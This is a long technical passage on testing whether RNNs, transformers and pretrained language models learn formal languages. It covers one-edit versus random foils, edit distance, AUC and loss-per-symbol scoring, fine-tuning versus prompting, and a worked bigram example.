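There were four test sets for each language, with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical strings, so guessing would score 0.5. The short strings had 20 to 29 symbols, like the training strings, and the long ones had 31 to 50. The foils were either random strings or strings one edit away from a grammatical one. Averaged over everything, accuracy was 0.944 on short strings with random foils, 0.888 on long strings with random foils, 0.781 on short strings with one-edit foils and 0.734 on long strings with one-edit foils. The results for each kind of network were:

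| Network | Short, random | Long, random | Short, one edit | Long, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 0.948 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.662 |
| LSTM | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| GRU | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Transformer | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.758 | 0.690 |

(The overall averages differ slightly from the averages of these columns, probably because they give each class of languages equal weight.)

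Changing the foils lowered accuracy much more than lengthening the strings did. The transformer's accuracy fell by 20 points when one-edit foils replaced random ones on short strings, and by 8 points when longer strings replaced short ones with random foils. Van der Poel and colleagues concluded that high accuracy on random foils does not show that a network has learned the language. That conclusion holds whatever caused the drop, but the cause is less clear, for three reasons.

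The averages include networks trained on only 1,000 strings. Average accuracy over the four test sets was 0.769 for the smallest training sets and 0.887 for the largest, so some of the errors probably came from too little training data.

The training data also contained no one-edit foils, except any that arose by chance. If a network learned a crude rule that separated grammatical strings from random ones, little in the training data could correct it. The one-edit test therefore measures how well a network handles an unfamiliar kind of foil as well as how precisely it can learn a language.

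The grammatical strings in the one-edit sets are also unusual, because each must be a string that a single edit can make ungrammatical. For example, in the language that requires aa, a string with aa in two separate places never appears, since no single edit can remove both.

### Rejection sampling for other kinds of language

The exact method needs an automaton, so it works only for regular languages. The method Butoi and colleagues used for their benchmark, FLaRe, needs only a way to sample grammatical strings and a membership check. It therefore also works for other languages, such as the language of strings made up of some string, a marker and the same string again.

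Their program makes a foil by proposing strings until one fails the membership check. Half of the proposals are random strings. The other half are grammatical strings with a random number of edits, drawn from a geometric distribution with one edit half the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on. For each edit, the program picks insertion, deletion or replacement with equal probability, then a random position and, for insertions and replacements, a random symbol.

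The proposals are split evenly between random strings and edited strings, but the foils kept from them can have a different mix. For example, the language First contains all strings of 0s and 1s that start with 1. Half of all random strings start with 0, so half of the random proposals are kept. Only about one random edit in 30 makes a grammatical string of 20 symbols ungrammatical, so few of the edited proposals are kept. At that length, nearly nine out of ten foils would be random strings.

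Rejection sampling also becomes impractical when few strings are ungrammatical. In the language of all strings over 64 symbols that never contain aa, only about 1 in 220 random strings of length 20 is ungrammatical, and random edits to grammatical strings produce a foil even less often. Van der Poel and colleagues instead sample directly from an automaton that accepts exactly the ungrammatical strings. They still had to use fairly long strings because some languages have few or no short foils. In one of theirs, the shortest foil has 12 symbols.

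### What FLaRe found

Butoi and colleagues trained small classifiers on 18 languages and included edited foils in the training data. For each language, they used 10,000 training strings of up to 40 symbols and tested the networks on strings of up to 500. They trained 40 networks of each kind with different settings and reported the accuracy of the best one on the test set, so these scores show what an architecture can do at its best. Some of the results were:

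| Language | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that start with 1 (First) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strings with an odd number of 1s (Parity) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 01 repeated any number of times | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced brackets of two types, nested up to three deep | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| A string, a marker and the same string again | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A string followed directly by its reversal | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
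| Moves around a ring, then the final position | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The recurrent networks usually did better than the transformer. The only non-regular language on which any network was perfect was the language of strings with more 1s than 0s. Doubling the size of the networks rarely helped.

In most of these languages, a network can score 0.86 while only guessing on the edited foils. Half of the test strings are grammatical and about a quarter are random, so a network that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score 0.875. Ten of the transformer's 18 best scores fall between 0.86 and 0.88. These scores don't prove that the transformers were guessing on edited foils, and on one language, binary addition, Butoi and colleagues found that the transformer also rejected grammatical strings. But they show why experimenters should report accuracy on random and edited foils separately.

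A string in the ring language is a sequence of steps left, steps right and pauses on a ring of five positions, followed by a digit for the position where the moves end. All three kinds of network stalled at a score of 0.93. Butoi and colleagues examined the errors and found that the networks had trouble with foils that had the right format but the wrong final digit. A rough calculation from the sampling procedure suggests that such foils make up about 7% of the test, so a network that checked only the format would score about 0.93. Larger networks, more training data and more edited foils did not solve the problem.

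For both repeated 01 and the bracket language, Butoi and colleagues also computed the true edit distance between each of 50 new foils and the language, and compared it with the transformer's classification loss, the negative log probability it gave to the correct label. The loss was highest for foils one or two edits away. Fifty strings are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the MLRegTest results. Unfamiliarity cannot explain it here, because the training data contained many foils this close to the language.

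Length also affects accuracy. The transformers correctly classified 97% to 99% of new strings of up to 40 symbols from the bracket language, and they were almost perfect on repeated 01 at these lengths. They failed on close foils mainly when the strings were much longer than those in training. In MLRegTest, by contrast, the transformer scored only 0.758 on one-edit foils of the same length as its training strings. The comparison is imperfect because the languages differ, but it suggests that much of the drop on short strings in MLRegTest came from training only on random foils.

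### Number of edits and true distance

The number of edits the experimenter made is an upper bound on a foil's distance from the language. For example, inserting a 4 after the 6 in 6 5 8 7 3 1 and deleting the final 1 gives 6 4 5 8 7 3. This string is two edits away from the original but only one edit away from another grammatical string, 6 4 5 8 7 3 1. Edits can also undo each other.

This matters when an experimenter wants to know how performance changes with distance from the language. Ghosh and colleagues group their foils by the number of edits they made, so some foils in the groups for two or more edits may be closer to the language than that number. Foils in the one-edit group are exactly one edit away, because they failed the membership check and so can't be in the language.

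The true distance from a string w to a language L is

d(w, L) = min d(w, u), over all strings u in L

For a language of 16 strings, we can compute the edit distance from a string w to each one and take the smallest. Butoi and colleagues give a general method for regular languages. They build an automaton that can turn w into any string, with weight 0 for copying a symbol and weight 1 for each insertion, deletion or replacement. They then combine it with the language's own automaton, so that it can produce only grammatical strings. The distance from w to the language is the smallest total weight of any path through the combined automaton.

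### Why distance means different things in different languages

In Parity, every ungrammatical string is exactly one edit away from the language, because changing any symbol switches the number of 1s between even and odd. Random foils and foils made with five random edits are therefore as close to the language as foils made with one.

In First, as in Parity, every ungrammatical string is one edit away from a grammatical one, because changing its initial 0 to a 1 makes it grammatical. Edit distance therefore can't explain why the best transformer scored 1.00 on First and 0.60 on Parity. The two languages differ in how many edits change whether a string is grammatical. In Parity, replacing any symbol does so, so a recogniser has to take every symbol into account. In First, at most three edits make a grammatical string ungrammatical: replacing the initial 1, inserting a 0 before it, and deleting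 it if the remaining string does not start with 1. A recogniser needs to look only at the first symbol. Butoi and colleagues note that earlier work also found that transformers struggle with languages in which small changes often affect membership.

Most languages fall somewhere between having all their foils close by and having most of them far away. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this for the Tomita grammars, seven small grammars over 0 and 1 that researchers have used as a standard test since the 1980s. For strings of one length, they computed how many replacements each grammatical string needs to become ungrammatical, and took the average. They did the same in the other direction and then averaged the two results:

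| Grammar | Grammatical strings | Length 8 | Length 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 10 repeated | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | The numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these can be missing) | 1.17 | 1.75 |

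Grammar 1, for example, has only one string of length 14, and a single replacement makes it ungrammatical. An ungrammatical string contains seven 0s on average, and all of them must be replaced to make it grammatical. The average across the two groups is therefore four replacements.

These differences determine how much one-edit foils add to a test. Of the 16,383 ungrammatical strings of length 14 for grammar 1, only 14 are a single replacement away from the language, so random foils will almost always miss them. For grammar 5, all 8,192 ungrammatical strings of that length are a single replacement away, so a test with random foils is already a one-edit test. The MLRegTest results fit this, since longer strings lowered accuracy more than one-edit foils did in the languages that require counting in cycles, as Parity does. The same happened in one other class, for which this explanation is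 less obvious.

Wang and colleagues also trained five kinds of recurrent network on the seven languages and tried to reconstruct each language's automaton from the networks' internal states. For most kinds of network, the reconstruction was less successful when grammatical and ungrammatical strings were closer together. However, grammars 5 and 6, where the two sets of strings are closest, also require a network to count in cycles over the whole string, so closeness may not be the only reason.

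The distance between two strings depends on which edits are allowed. Wang and colleagues compare only strings of the same length, so they allow replacements but no insertions or deletions. For grammar 2, the string 01010101 is eight edits away from 10101010, because the two differ at every position. With insertions and deletions, it is only two edits away, because deleting the 0 at the start and adding a 0 at the end gives 10101010.

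### Length, type and position of the edit

Insertions and deletions change a string's length, and sometimes the length alone is enough to identify the foil. In the language of repeated 01, every grammatical string has an even number of symbols, so one insertion or deletion always makes the length odd. A classifier could reject all these foils without using the order of the symbols. Length also affects a language model's total loss, because each symbol adds a term. Using only replacements avoids both problems, but it leaves out foils such as 6 5 8 7 3, where the mistake is stopping too early. It is better to use all three types of edit and report the results for each separately. With random foils, the experimenter can draw strings of the same lengths as the grammatical ones, as Ghosh and colleagues do.

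The sampling method determines how common each type of edit is. Deletions account for 6 of the 109 foils of 6 5 8 7 3 1, so they make up about 6% of a sample drawn uniformly from those foils. If the experimenter chooses the type of edit first, as in FLaRe, about a third of the foils are deletions. A larger alphabet widens this gap because it adds symbols to insert or substitute but none to delete. A string of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 64 has up to 2,604 neighbours, at most 20 of them from deletions. Two experimenters could therefore both report results on one-edit foils while using very different tests.

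The position of an edit matters for a similar reason. Random edits are spread evenly along the string, but the rule the experimenter is testing may apply in only one place. With brackets, for example, an edit deep inside several nested pairs may be harder to detect than one between two complete groups. An average over random positions can hide a complete failure at one position, just as the overall score for the ring language hid the networks' failure to follow the moves. Experimenters can avoid this by recording where each edit was and what it changed, then comparing the results.

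### Duplicates and strings from the training data

The same foil can come from several grammatical strings. For example, 6 7 5 8 7 3 1 can be made by an insertion into 6 5 8 7 3 1 or a replacement in 6 4 5 8 7 3 1. If the experimenter samples pairs of a grammatical string and a foil with equal probability, this foil is twice as likely to appear as one with a single grammatical neighbour. Random editing adds another imbalance, because it can produce 6 5 5 8 7 3 1 by inserting the extra 5 on either side of the original 5. Removing duplicates from the test set stops the most common foils from dominating the score.

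For a classifier, test foils must also be absent from the training data, or the network could remember their labels. Van der Poel and colleagues kept every training and validation string out of their test sets and used each one-edit pair only once. Some languages have too few short grammatical strings to hold any out. The language of repeated 01 has only 21 strings of up to 40 symbols, counting the empty one, so a large training set will contain them all. Butoi and colleagues could therefore test this language on new grammatical strings only by using longer ones.

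### Trained classifiers and language models

MLRegTest and FLaRe both test classifiers, so their results show whether a given architecture can learn to recognise a language from labelled strings. A high score on close foils is good evidence that it can, at least at the tested lengths. A low score is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the same architecture might succeed with more data, other settings or different foils. One MLRegTest language requires an even number of a's in strings over 16 symbols. After training on 1,000 strings, the GRU classified 99.96% of the long one-edit test set correctly and the transformer 80.92%, while the LSTM and the simple RNN scored at chance. But in FLaRe, which used different data and settings, the LSTM and the simple RNN both learned Parity perfectly.

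A language model trains only on grammatical strings, and only to predict the next symbol. This can make the same language much harder or easier to learn.

Parity shows how a grammar can be harder to learn as a language model than as a classifier. Take all strings of 20 symbols with an odd number of 1s, each equally likely. There are 2¹⁹ of them, so the lowest possible average loss is 19 bits. A language model that treats each symbol as a coin flip and always stops after 20 symbols has a loss of 20 bits. This is only one bit above the minimum, even though the model ignores parity, because the number of 1s matters only for predicting the last symbol. The model also assigns a loss of 20 bits to every foil made by replacement, so its AUC on these foils is 0.5. A classifier that ignores parity is right only half the time, and every training string provides a signal for correcting it. An LSTM that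 learns Parity as a classifier may therefore fail to learn it as a language model.

Learning from grammatical strings alone can also be an advantage. A classifier trained on random foils can succeed with a crude rule that separates those particular foils from the language. A language model sees no foils, so it can't learn that shortcut and has to predict every symbol. For example, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on grammatical strings only, and with enough examples all 18 models reached an AUC above 0.99 on one-edit foils.

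Butoi and colleagues trained some of their classifiers both to classify whole strings and to predict the next symbol of grammatical ones. Adding the prediction task had no consistent effect. In one set of experiments on Parity, none of ten simple RNNs scored above 0.53 without the extra task, but at least one was perfect with it. In another set, at least one of ten LSTMs was perfect without the extra task, but none did better than chance with it. Across all the languages, training on classification alone gave the best results more often than any combination of tasks.

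The scores of trained classifiers therefore can't replace a test of a language model, but the ungrammatical strings can be reused. An experimenter can train a language model on only the grammatical strings from MLRegTest and then compare its loss on the two strings in each one-edit pair.

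## Running the discriminative test on a language model's probabilities

Any language model that outputs next-symbol probabilities can take the discriminative test once it has seen examples of the language. Ghosh and colleagues ran the test on pretrained models, without giving them instructions or a description of the grammar. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample strings from a probabilistic grammar and divide the distinct ones between a training set and a test set.
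2. Teach the model the training strings, either by fine-tuning or by listing them in the prompt with a separator, such as a semicolon, between them.
3. Make foils by random edits to grammatical strings.
4. Compute the model's loss per symbol on every test string and every foil. A prompted model reads the same list of examples before each string, while a fine-tuned model reads the string alone.
5. Compute the AUC.

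Fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights over 50 passes through the training strings, and Ghosh and colleagues reported the score from the best pass. For prompting, they repeated the list of examples 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and reported the best score. If they chose by the score on the test strings, this slightly favoured fine-tuning, because its best score came from 50 options instead of five. They ran each experiment three times with different training strings.

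### Computing an AUC by hand

Suppose a model has learned the 16-string language imperfectly and assigns the losses below, in bits, to three grammatical strings and three foils. The loss per symbol includes the end symbol, so a six-digit string has seven symbols.

| Grammatical string | Total | Per symbol | Foil | Total | Per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 5 8 7 3 1 | 4.2 | 0.60 | 6 5 8 7 3 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
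| 8 7 3 1 6 5 | 4.9 | 0.70 | 8 7 3 2 6 5 | 7.7 | 1.10 |
| 9 8 7 1 2 3 6 4 5 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 9 8 7 1 2 1 6 4 5 | 9.5 | 0.95 |

There are nine ways to pair a grammatical string with a foil. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the grammatical string has the lower loss, with ties counting half. The grammatical string has the lower loss per symbol in all nine pairs, so the AUC is 1 on that measure. The long grammatical string 9 8 7 1 2 3 6 4 5 has a higher total loss than the two shorter foils, so the AUC for total loss is 7/9, or 0.78.

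With 1,024 strings of each kind there are over a million comparisons, but sorting the strings avoids going through them one by one. We rank all the strings from the highest loss to the lowest and add up the ranks of the n grammatical ones. Subtracting n(n + 1)/2 from this sum gives the number of comparisons in which the grammatical string has the lower loss. By total loss, the grammatical strings above have ranks 2, 5 and 6, so the number is 13 − 6 = 7.

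An AUC of 1 means that a single threshold separates the test strings from the foils. In the table, any threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 bits per symbol separates them.

### Total loss and loss per symbol

Total loss grows with length, and this matters a lot in the first language that Ghosh and colleagues used. Its strings consist of blocks, each containing an A, a B and a C from the running example in some order. Half of the strings have five blocks and half have eight. Every choice between rules has probability one half, so the perfect model's total loss is 23 bits on every five-block string and 36 bits on every eight-block string. The average lengths are 37.5 and 60 digits, so the loss per digit is about 0.6 bits in both groups.

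Now suppose that a model has nearly learned this language and that its loss on every foil is 10 bits higher than on the string the foil came from. Short foils have a total loss of 33 bits, less than the 36 bits of long grammatical strings. A quarter of all comparisons are between a long grammatical string and a short foil, and ranking by total loss gets all of these wrong, so the AUC is 0.75. Ranking by loss per symbol gives an AUC above 0.999, because the extra 10 bits raise the average by about 0.27 for short foils and 0.17 for long ones, while the averages of grammatical strings rarely differ by more than 0.1.

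Loss per symbol can also wrongly favor a foil made by inserting a symbol, because a symbol whose loss is below the string's average lowers that average. If a string has a total loss of 20 bits over 10 steps, inserting a symbol with a loss of 1 bit, with the other losses unchanged, raises the total to 21 bits but lowers the average from 2.0 to 1.91. Deletions can have the opposite effect. If a deletion removes a symbol with a loss of 3 bits from the original string and raises the next symbol's loss by 2 bits, the total falls to 19 bits but the average rises to 2.11.

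Leaving out the end symbol causes errors whether strings are scored by total or average loss. Ghosh and colleagues leave it out, averaging over only the symbols of the string. Without the end symbol, the perfect model for the 16-string language has a total loss of 3 bits on the foil 9 8 7 1 2 3 6, or 0.43 per symbol. Every grammatical string has a total loss of 4 bits and an average of at least 0.44, so this foil ranks ahead of all 16 on both measures. The effect on Ghosh and colleagues' results is probably small. Strings in their first language have about 49 digits on average, so if a third of the edits are deletions, only about one foil in 150 has lost its last digit. An experimenter can avoid the problem by counting the separator as the end symbol when prompting a model, or by including an end symbol in the training strings when fine-tuning one.

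### Scoring within pairs

The AUC compares every grammatical string with every foil. An alternative is to compare each foil only with the string it came from, and report the share of pairs in which the grammatical string has the lower loss. In the table above, this share is 3 out of 3 by either measure of loss. Pairing removes most of the differences in length and difficulty, since the two strings in a pair are nearly identical.

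If the AUC is 1, accuracy within pairs is also 1, because the AUC's comparisons include the pairs, but the reverse doesn't hold. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) computed both scores for six models on 67,000 English minimal pairs. The AUC was between 0.58 and 0.62, while accuracy within pairs was between 0.75 and 0.80. Hu and colleagues explain this kind of gap by the fact that English sentences convey different messages, some much more probable than others.

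A high score within pairs may have nothing to do with grammar. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) studied whether loss can reveal that a sentence was in a model's training data. In one comparison, he took sentences from novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage". The original had the lower loss in more than 90% of the pairs, by about 0.58 bits per token on average. The gap was about the same whether the original occurred once in the training data or a hundred times. Nik Khah concluded that the model was favouring the author's choice of word. Such swaps usually leave a sentence grammatical, so a model can score above 0.9 within pairs even when neither sentence breaks a grammatical rule. The AUC on a similar set of sentences was only 0.60.

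Length can cause the same problem, because every deletion makes a foil shorter than its original and every insertion makes it longer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark in many languages, reports the AUC that length alone would achieve at separating items with an error from items without one. The median across languages was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but in Kinyarwanda the AUC was about 0.96. An experimenter using an artificial language can run the same check for each type of edit.

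### Scoring a string against all its neighbours

Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule, which they leave for future work. A string counts as learned only if its loss is lower than that of every ungrammatical string near it. With one-edit foils, the string 6 5 8 7 3 1 must have lower loss than all 109 foils. A model that won each comparison independently with probability 0.99 would win all 109 only a third of the time.

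This score can reveal failures that the other two miss. In the table, 8 7 3 1 6 5 has a lower loss than 8 7 3 2 6 5. But if the model's loss on 8 7 3 1 6 were only 0.65 bits per symbol, the model would not have learned the full string, because the truncated one would have a lower loss. The stricter rule always includes this foil, while random sampling includes it only occasionally.

The rule takes a lot of computation for long strings. A string of 49 digits has up to 842 neighbours, so testing 1,024 such strings means scoring more than 800,000 others. The rule also requires the loss to include the end symbol. Without it, the perfect model for the 16-string language fails on the four strings that end in C A 6 5. The final 5 adds 1 bit of loss, more than the average symbol, so deleting it lowers the loss per symbol. When the end symbol is included, all 16 strings pass.

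### How fine-tuned and prompted models performed

Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and OPT families, ranging from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The six languages combined two grammars with three alphabets. The number of training strings doubled at each step from 1 to 1,024.

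The models' loss on nearby foils fell along with their loss on grammatical strings. We should expect this even from a model that learns well. A model that assigns equal probability to each of nine digits has a loss of 3.17 bits per symbol on any string. Suppose it then learns the language, so that its loss averages 0.6 bits on a permitted symbol and is 10 bits on a forbidden one. Its average loss on a foil with 48 permitted symbols and one forbidden symbol is then 0.79 bits. This is three quarters lower than before, although the model has learned to give the forbidden symbol a low probability. With few examples, the losses of grammatical strings and foils often overlapped. The AUC rose with the number of examples and was higher for foils with more edits.

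The fine-tuned models' AUCs above 0.99 on one-edit foils came with larger training sets, such as 512 strings of the first language. Prompting gave much more varied results. Ghosh and colleagues compared all the models with up to 32 examples, the most that fit into every model's context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. A string takes about 50 tokens, and the OPT models can read only about 2,000. The average AUCs were:

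| Family | Fine-tuned (average over 1, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 examples) | Prompted (up to 32 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The columns use different numbers of examples, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of fine-tuning. When fine-tuning and prompting used the same number, fine-tuning did better in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

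Larger models were not consistently better at learning from a prompt. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an AUC of at least 0.75, while Llama-3.1-8B's was below 0.6. Repeating the examples in the prompt made the results worse and used up space that could have held new ones.

For models with long context windows, Ghosh and colleagues extended the prompt to as many as 1,536 examples, or about 77,000 tokens. They compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt, which a model can copy. In most models the two losses converged, which left little for further examples to improve. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both losses then rose as the prompt became very long.

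They also correlated the losses of the fine-tuned and prompted versions of a model on the same test strings, to see whether the same strings were difficult for both. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall with more examples. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that the two methods learn the language differently as they improve. Small random errors could also explain the fall. In their first language, the perfect model's loss per symbol is almost the same for every string. As both versions approach it, the real differences in difficulty between strings shrink, so the errors have a larger effect on the correlation.

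### Altered grammars and unfamiliar tokens

Ghosh and colleagues next took models that had learned the first language and tested them on five altered versions of it. The first version changes one rule, so that A becomes 1 3 2 instead of 1 2 3. Each later version keeps the earlier changes and adds another. Fine-tuned and prompted models performed about equally on these versions, and both did well only on the first version.

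That success shows a limit of the test. Each string of the altered language contains five or eight A's, and each A has an even chance of being 1 3 2, which the original grammar forbids, so about 98% of the strings contain at least one forbidden piece. The model still gave them lower loss than foils made by editing them further, probably because the further edit added another unexpected symbol. A model can therefore get a high AUC on one-edit foils even if it has learned a slightly different language. To find out which of the two languages the model has learned, the experimenter would have to compare its loss on strings of the original language with its loss on strings of the altered one.

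The choice of symbols mattered more than the choice of grammar. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammars with digits, with Latin letters and with under-trained tokens, vocabulary entries that hardly ever occurred in the model's training data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which they examined in most detail, prompting worked worst with the under-trained tokens. Fine-tuning was more robust, presumably because it can teach a model to use unfamiliar tokens.

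Familiarity with the symbols may also explain why Llama 3 did worse than the older Llama 2. Llama 2 splits every number into single digits, but Llama 3 has tokens for whole numbers of up to three digits, so long runs of single-digit tokens were rare in its training data. Each digit is a separate symbol in the two grammars, which suits Llama 2 better. Comparing the two families on the Latin alphabet would help test this explanation.

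### Comparing one model's AUC with another's

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the AUC mainly because they consider it comparable across models and between fine-tuning and prompting, unlike loss. They argue that a model scores the grammatical strings and the foils with the same weights and the same prompt, so any bias from the weights or the prompt cancels out. Ghosh, Gummadi and Terzi make the same claim in *A Formal Language Benchmark for LLMs*, which proposes formal languages as a standard benchmark.

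The argument is correct for biases that preserve the order of the strings by loss. Adding a constant to every loss, doubling every loss, or applying any other increasing function leaves the AUC unchanged. For example, the earlier model that puts 10% of its probability on tokens outside the alphabet has a per-symbol loss 0.15 bits higher on every string, so the AUC based on per-symbol loss stays the same. An AUC based on total loss could change, because the increase in total loss is larger for longer strings.

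A bias against one symbol does not cancel. Suppose a second model matches the one in the table except that it gives the digit 9 a sixteenth of the probability the first model does and moves the rest to tokens outside the alphabet. This adds 4 bits to the loss on every 9. The loss on 9 8 7 1 2 3 6 4 5 rises from 0.80 to 1.20 bits per symbol, above the losses on two of the foils. The AUC falls from 1 to 0.78, even though both models have learned equally well which digit may follow which.

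Scoring within pairs solves the problem when the foil also contains a 9, as in 9 8 7 1 2 1 6 4 5, because both losses rise by the same amount. It does not help when the edit removes the 9, as in 5 8 7 1 2 3 6 4 5. This foil avoids the extra 4 bits, so the model may give it a lower loss than the grammatical string.

Language models also tend to repeat material from their prompt, so a foil that resembles one of the examples may have a lower loss than a grammatical string that resembles none of them. The prompt can therefore affect strings differently even though, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, it is identical for every string the model scores. A fine-tuned model that has memorised its training strings can likewise assign a lower loss to a foil that resembles one of them.

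A measure called SLOR corrects for some of these biases. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a set of minimal pairs in Romanian, uses it to decide which sentence of a pair a model favours:

SLOR(s) = [log q(s) − log u(s)] / number of tokens in s

Here q(s) is the model's probability for the string, and u(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of its tokens, so a string isn't penalized just for containing rare tokens. The correction works only if the frequencies reflect the model's bias. In an artificial language, the token 9 may be common in the training strings while a pretrained model still gives it too low a probability. A more direct check is to score the same strings before teaching the model the language. Any AUC well above 0.5 then must come from biases the model already had.

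The AUC puts every model on the same scale, whatever its vocabulary or typical loss. If one model scores 0.78 and another 0.61 on the same strings after the same examples, the first has separated the grammatical strings from the ungrammatical ones better. That may be because it learned more of the grammar or because it was more familiar with the symbols.

Scores on different languages are harder to compare. If a rule has a probability of 0.025, each use of it adds 5.3 bits to a string's negative log probability, even under the perfect model. Two uses add 10.6 bits, while a forbidden symbol that a model gives a probability of 1/1000 adds only about 10. A good model may therefore have a lower AUC on a language with rare rules than on one whose rules are all equally likely.

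### What scores near 1 can miss

Once all 18 fine-tuned models score above 0.99, the AUC is of little use for ranking them. With about a thousand strings of each kind, an AUC of 0.99 has a standard error of roughly 0.002. Reporting 1 minus the AUC makes differences near the top easier to see, since a model at 0.999 makes a tenth as many wrong comparisons as one at 0.99. The number of examples a model needs to reach a given score is more informative than its final score.

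The remaining errors may all involve the same rule. In the study's second grammar, a 5, 6, 7 or 8 in the middle of the string requires a 1, 2, 3 or 4, respectively, at the end. In one sample string of 37 digits, the 24th is a 7 and the last is a 3. A random edit breaks this rule alone only if it replaces one of those two digits with another from the same group of four. If a third of the edits are replacements, such foils make up about 0.7% of the total for a string of this length. A model that ignored the rule and guessed on these foils, but got everything else right, would have an AUC of about 0.997. To test whether a model has learned the rule, the experimenter has to deliberately make foils that break it and report their AUC separately.

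Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only context-free languages, whose grammars replace one placeholder at a time, regardless of what surrounds it. Both of their languages are also finite, because each placeholder turns only into symbols of a lower level, so no rule can apply inside its own output. The first language has about 34 billion strings. An automaton with a fixed number of states can recognise any finite language, so these results do not show whether the models can learn unlimited nesting.

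Dong, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, cover a wider range of languages. The Chomsky hierarchy orders classes of languages by how powerful a grammar must be to generate them, from regular languages through context-free ones to classes that need more powerful grammars. Models can do badly even on languages low in the hierarchy. Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs*, used random regular languages whose automata have only three states, and found that large language models did worse than simple n-gram models at both recognising and producing strings.

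The 18 models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their weak results with 32 examples are little evidence of what current models can learn from a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to get better at learning from prompts, but they expect fine-tuning to improve too and stay ahead. On their measure, however, fine-tuned models with 512 examples already score close to the maximum, so a prompted model that reached 0.99 on the same language would match them. Only a harder language or stricter foils could then show which method had learned more.

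## A worked example in which the two tests disagree

A model can do well on either test and badly on the other. We can show this with two simple models of the 16-string language, which is small enough for us to calculate every result exactly. One is a bigram model, which has learned only which symbols follow which. The other has memorised four strings.

### A bigram model of the language

To fit a bigram model, list all 16 strings and count how often each symbol follows each other symbol. For example, every string contains exactly one 3. In eight strings the A is 3 1, so a 1 comes next. In the other eight the A is 1 2 3, and after the 3 four strings end and four continue with a 6. After a 3, the model therefore gives 1 a probability of 1/2, and 6 and the end symbol 1/4 each. The full table is:

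| After | Next symbol and its probability |
|---|---|
| start | 6 (1/2), 8 (1/4), 9 (1/4) |
| 1 | 2 (1/2), 6 (1/4), end (1/4) |
| 2 | 3 (1) |
| 3 | 1 (1/2), 6 (1/4), end (1/4) |
| 4 | 5 (1) |
| 5 | end (1/2), 8 (1/4), 9 (1/4) |
| 6 | 4 (1/2), 5 (1/2) |
| 7 | 1 (1/2), 3 (1/2) |
| 8 | 7 (1) |
| 9 | 8 (1) |

For 6 5 8 7 3 1 the probabilities are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and their product is 1/256. The other 15 grammatical strings have the same probability, so the loss is 8 bits on each string, compared with a minimum of 4. Two of the extra bits come from the fact that a 1 or a 3 alone does not show whether the A is finished. The other two come from the model's failure to track which blocks have already appeared, which means it cannot determine when to stop.

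The 16 strings together get 16/256 of the probability, so only 6.25% of the model's samples are grammatical and the model does badly on the generative test. The other samples include fragments such as 6 5 8 7 3 and strings that are too long, such as 6 5 8 7 3 1 6 5.

### The same model on one-edit foils

The string 6 5 8 7 3 1 has 109 one-edit foils. Of these, 100 contain a pair of adjacent digits that never occurs in the language. Another seven, such as 5 8 7 3 1, start or end with a digit that cannot occur in that position. The bigram model gives all 107 a probability of zero.

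The other two foils are 6 5 8 7 1 and 6 5 8 7 3. Each has a probability of 1/128, twice that of the grammatical string, so ranking by total loss gets these two wrong. Ranking by loss per symbol gets all 109 right, because the grammatical string averages 1.14 bits per symbol (8 bits over seven steps) and these two foils average 1.17 (7 bits over six steps). If we leave out the end symbol, as Ghosh and colleagues do, all three strings average exactly 1 bit, so they tie.

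Loss per symbol succeeds here only by luck. For the longer string 6 4 5 9 8 7 3 1, removing the final 1 lowers the total loss from 8 bits to 7 and the average per symbol from 0.89 to 0.88, so the truncated foil scores better than the full string on both measures.

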